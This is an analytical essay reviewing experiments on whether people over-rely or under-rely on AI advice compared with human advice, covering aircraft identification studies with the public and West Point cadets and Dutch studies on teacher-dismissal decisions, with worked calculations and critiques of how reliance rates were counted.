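People might under-use automated advice because they distrust machines or because they prefer their own opinion to anyone else's. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving some people the same advice from a human. Horowitz and Kahn did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and identified them as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs.

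The researchers described each adviser's competence only in words, saying that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". As in the convoy experiment that described expertise in words, participants may have taken the same description to mean different levels of accuracy for a person and a machine.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it should have agreed with the participant's first answer about half the time. If participants changed their answer only when the advice disagreed with it, they did so in about 46% of disagreements.

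Horowitz and Kahn report that people switched their answers more often after advice from a well-tested human than from a well-tested AI, but that the AI prompted more switching when both were still in training. They suggest that people expect different things of humans and machines. Their regression casts doubt on this reversal. Describing the adviser as well tested rather than still in training raised switching by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human. The preference could reverse only if the description mattered more for the human, so any reversal must have been tiny.

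People's own skill made a clearer difference. After advice from an AI, participants who got none of the five practice aircraft right changed their answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. This makes sense because people who are often wrong have more to gain from advice. The average participant got 53% of the practice aircraft right, little better than guessing, and so had little reason to stick with their first answer.

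In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%.

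Neither group clearly preferred the AI. By the lower set of figures, cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, while the public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was not (4.6%). The public's rates barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. The cadets responded more sensibly to what they had read, but the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so we can't tell from their choices whether they recognised good advice. They also got 77% of practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public. They were still less likely than the public to follow wrong AI advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex,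 age, and knowledge of and trust in AI. But the public had taken part three years earlier and came from nine countries, so the effect of military training remains uncertain.

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked 605 Dutch adults to act as school board members and choose which of three teachers to let go. Each teacher had a written review from a personnel officer and a score out of 10 that predicted future performance. Participants read that the scores came from either an algorithm or human consultants, and had "an accuracy rate of 95%". The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst review.

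Only 11.5% of participants let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In a second study of 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Together, the two studies are compatible with people deferring to the algorithm anywhere from about two percentage points less to about four points more than to the consultants.

In a third study, 1,345 civil servants deferred less to the algorithm (4.8%) than to the consultants (8.6%). The study took place weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm to help select families for fraud checks, partly on the basis of nationality. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was smaller and not significant (6.9% and 8.8%). The scandal may therefore explain much of the result.

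Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted it as automation bias if people followed the algorithm more often than they followed the consultants, and found none. Their studies can't show whether people relied on either source more than its accuracy warranted. Participants rejected a 95% accurate prediction nearly nine times in ten, which looks like serious under-use, though they had no figure for the personnel officer's accuracy and it's unclear what 95% accuracy means for a score out of 10.

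People may also accept advice more readily when it fits their prejudices. In the second study, participants of Dutch descent followed the low score 12.3% of the time when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one, a difference that was significant only on a one-sided test. This gap did not change significantly when the score came from an algorithm. The civil servants, by contrast, followed the score less often for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0%) than for the Dutch one (8.3%).

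### How one dataset can show both over-reliance and under-reliance

Advice can correct a person who was wrong or mislead one who was right, so *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a separate rate for each. The hit rate is how often people accept right advice after a wrong first answer, and a low rate suggests under-reliance. The false-alarm rate is how often they accept wrong advice after a right first answer, which is the usual sign of over-reliance.

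Someone can have a poor score on both. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, with independent errors. If the person accepts half of the AI's useful corrections and 30% of its harmful ones, their final accuracy is

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 77.8%

The three parts are the cases where both were right, where the person was right to keep their answer, and where they were right to change it. The result is better than the person's own 70% but worse than the AI's 80%. The person rejected half of the useful corrections and still accepted many harmful ones.

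A person's accuracy can rise even when they follow more wrong advice. If the same person became more willing to accept advice, without getting better at telling good from bad, they might accept 85% of the useful corrections and 70% of the harmful ones. Their accuracy would rise to 80.6%. A researcher who counted only how often people followed wrong advice would call this a large increase in automation bias.

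*Beyond AI advice* also considers an alternative in which the person and the AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. If the second person is also right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent too, this method gives the right answer 82.6% of the time. Nobody has to judge when to give way, but the method takes another person's time.

In the West Point study, the rate at which people followed wrong AI advice depends heavily on which rounds are counted. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 3.9% of the easier rounds and members of the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The table shows the rates for stricter choices of rounds. The second row comes from the researchers' regression, and the third is a rough estimate that assumes people's first answers were as accurate as in practice.

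| Rounds counted | Public followed wrong advice | Cadets followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Only those where the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Only those where the AI was wrong and the first answer was right | about 35% | about 11% |

The researchers also report that the public rejected right advice in 45.1% of rounds and cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance in both groups. These figures almost certainly overstate under-reliance. The public's figure is 718 of 1,592 rounds, but the AI would have been right in only about 800. People would therefore have had to reject right advice about 90% of the time, even though about half of them would already have given the right answer and had nothing to change.

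Kahn and colleagues meant to include only rounds where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 1,592 is close to the total number of easier rounds where the public received AI advice, so they seem to have counted agreement as rejection. To measure under-reliance, they would need to count only the rounds where the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong.
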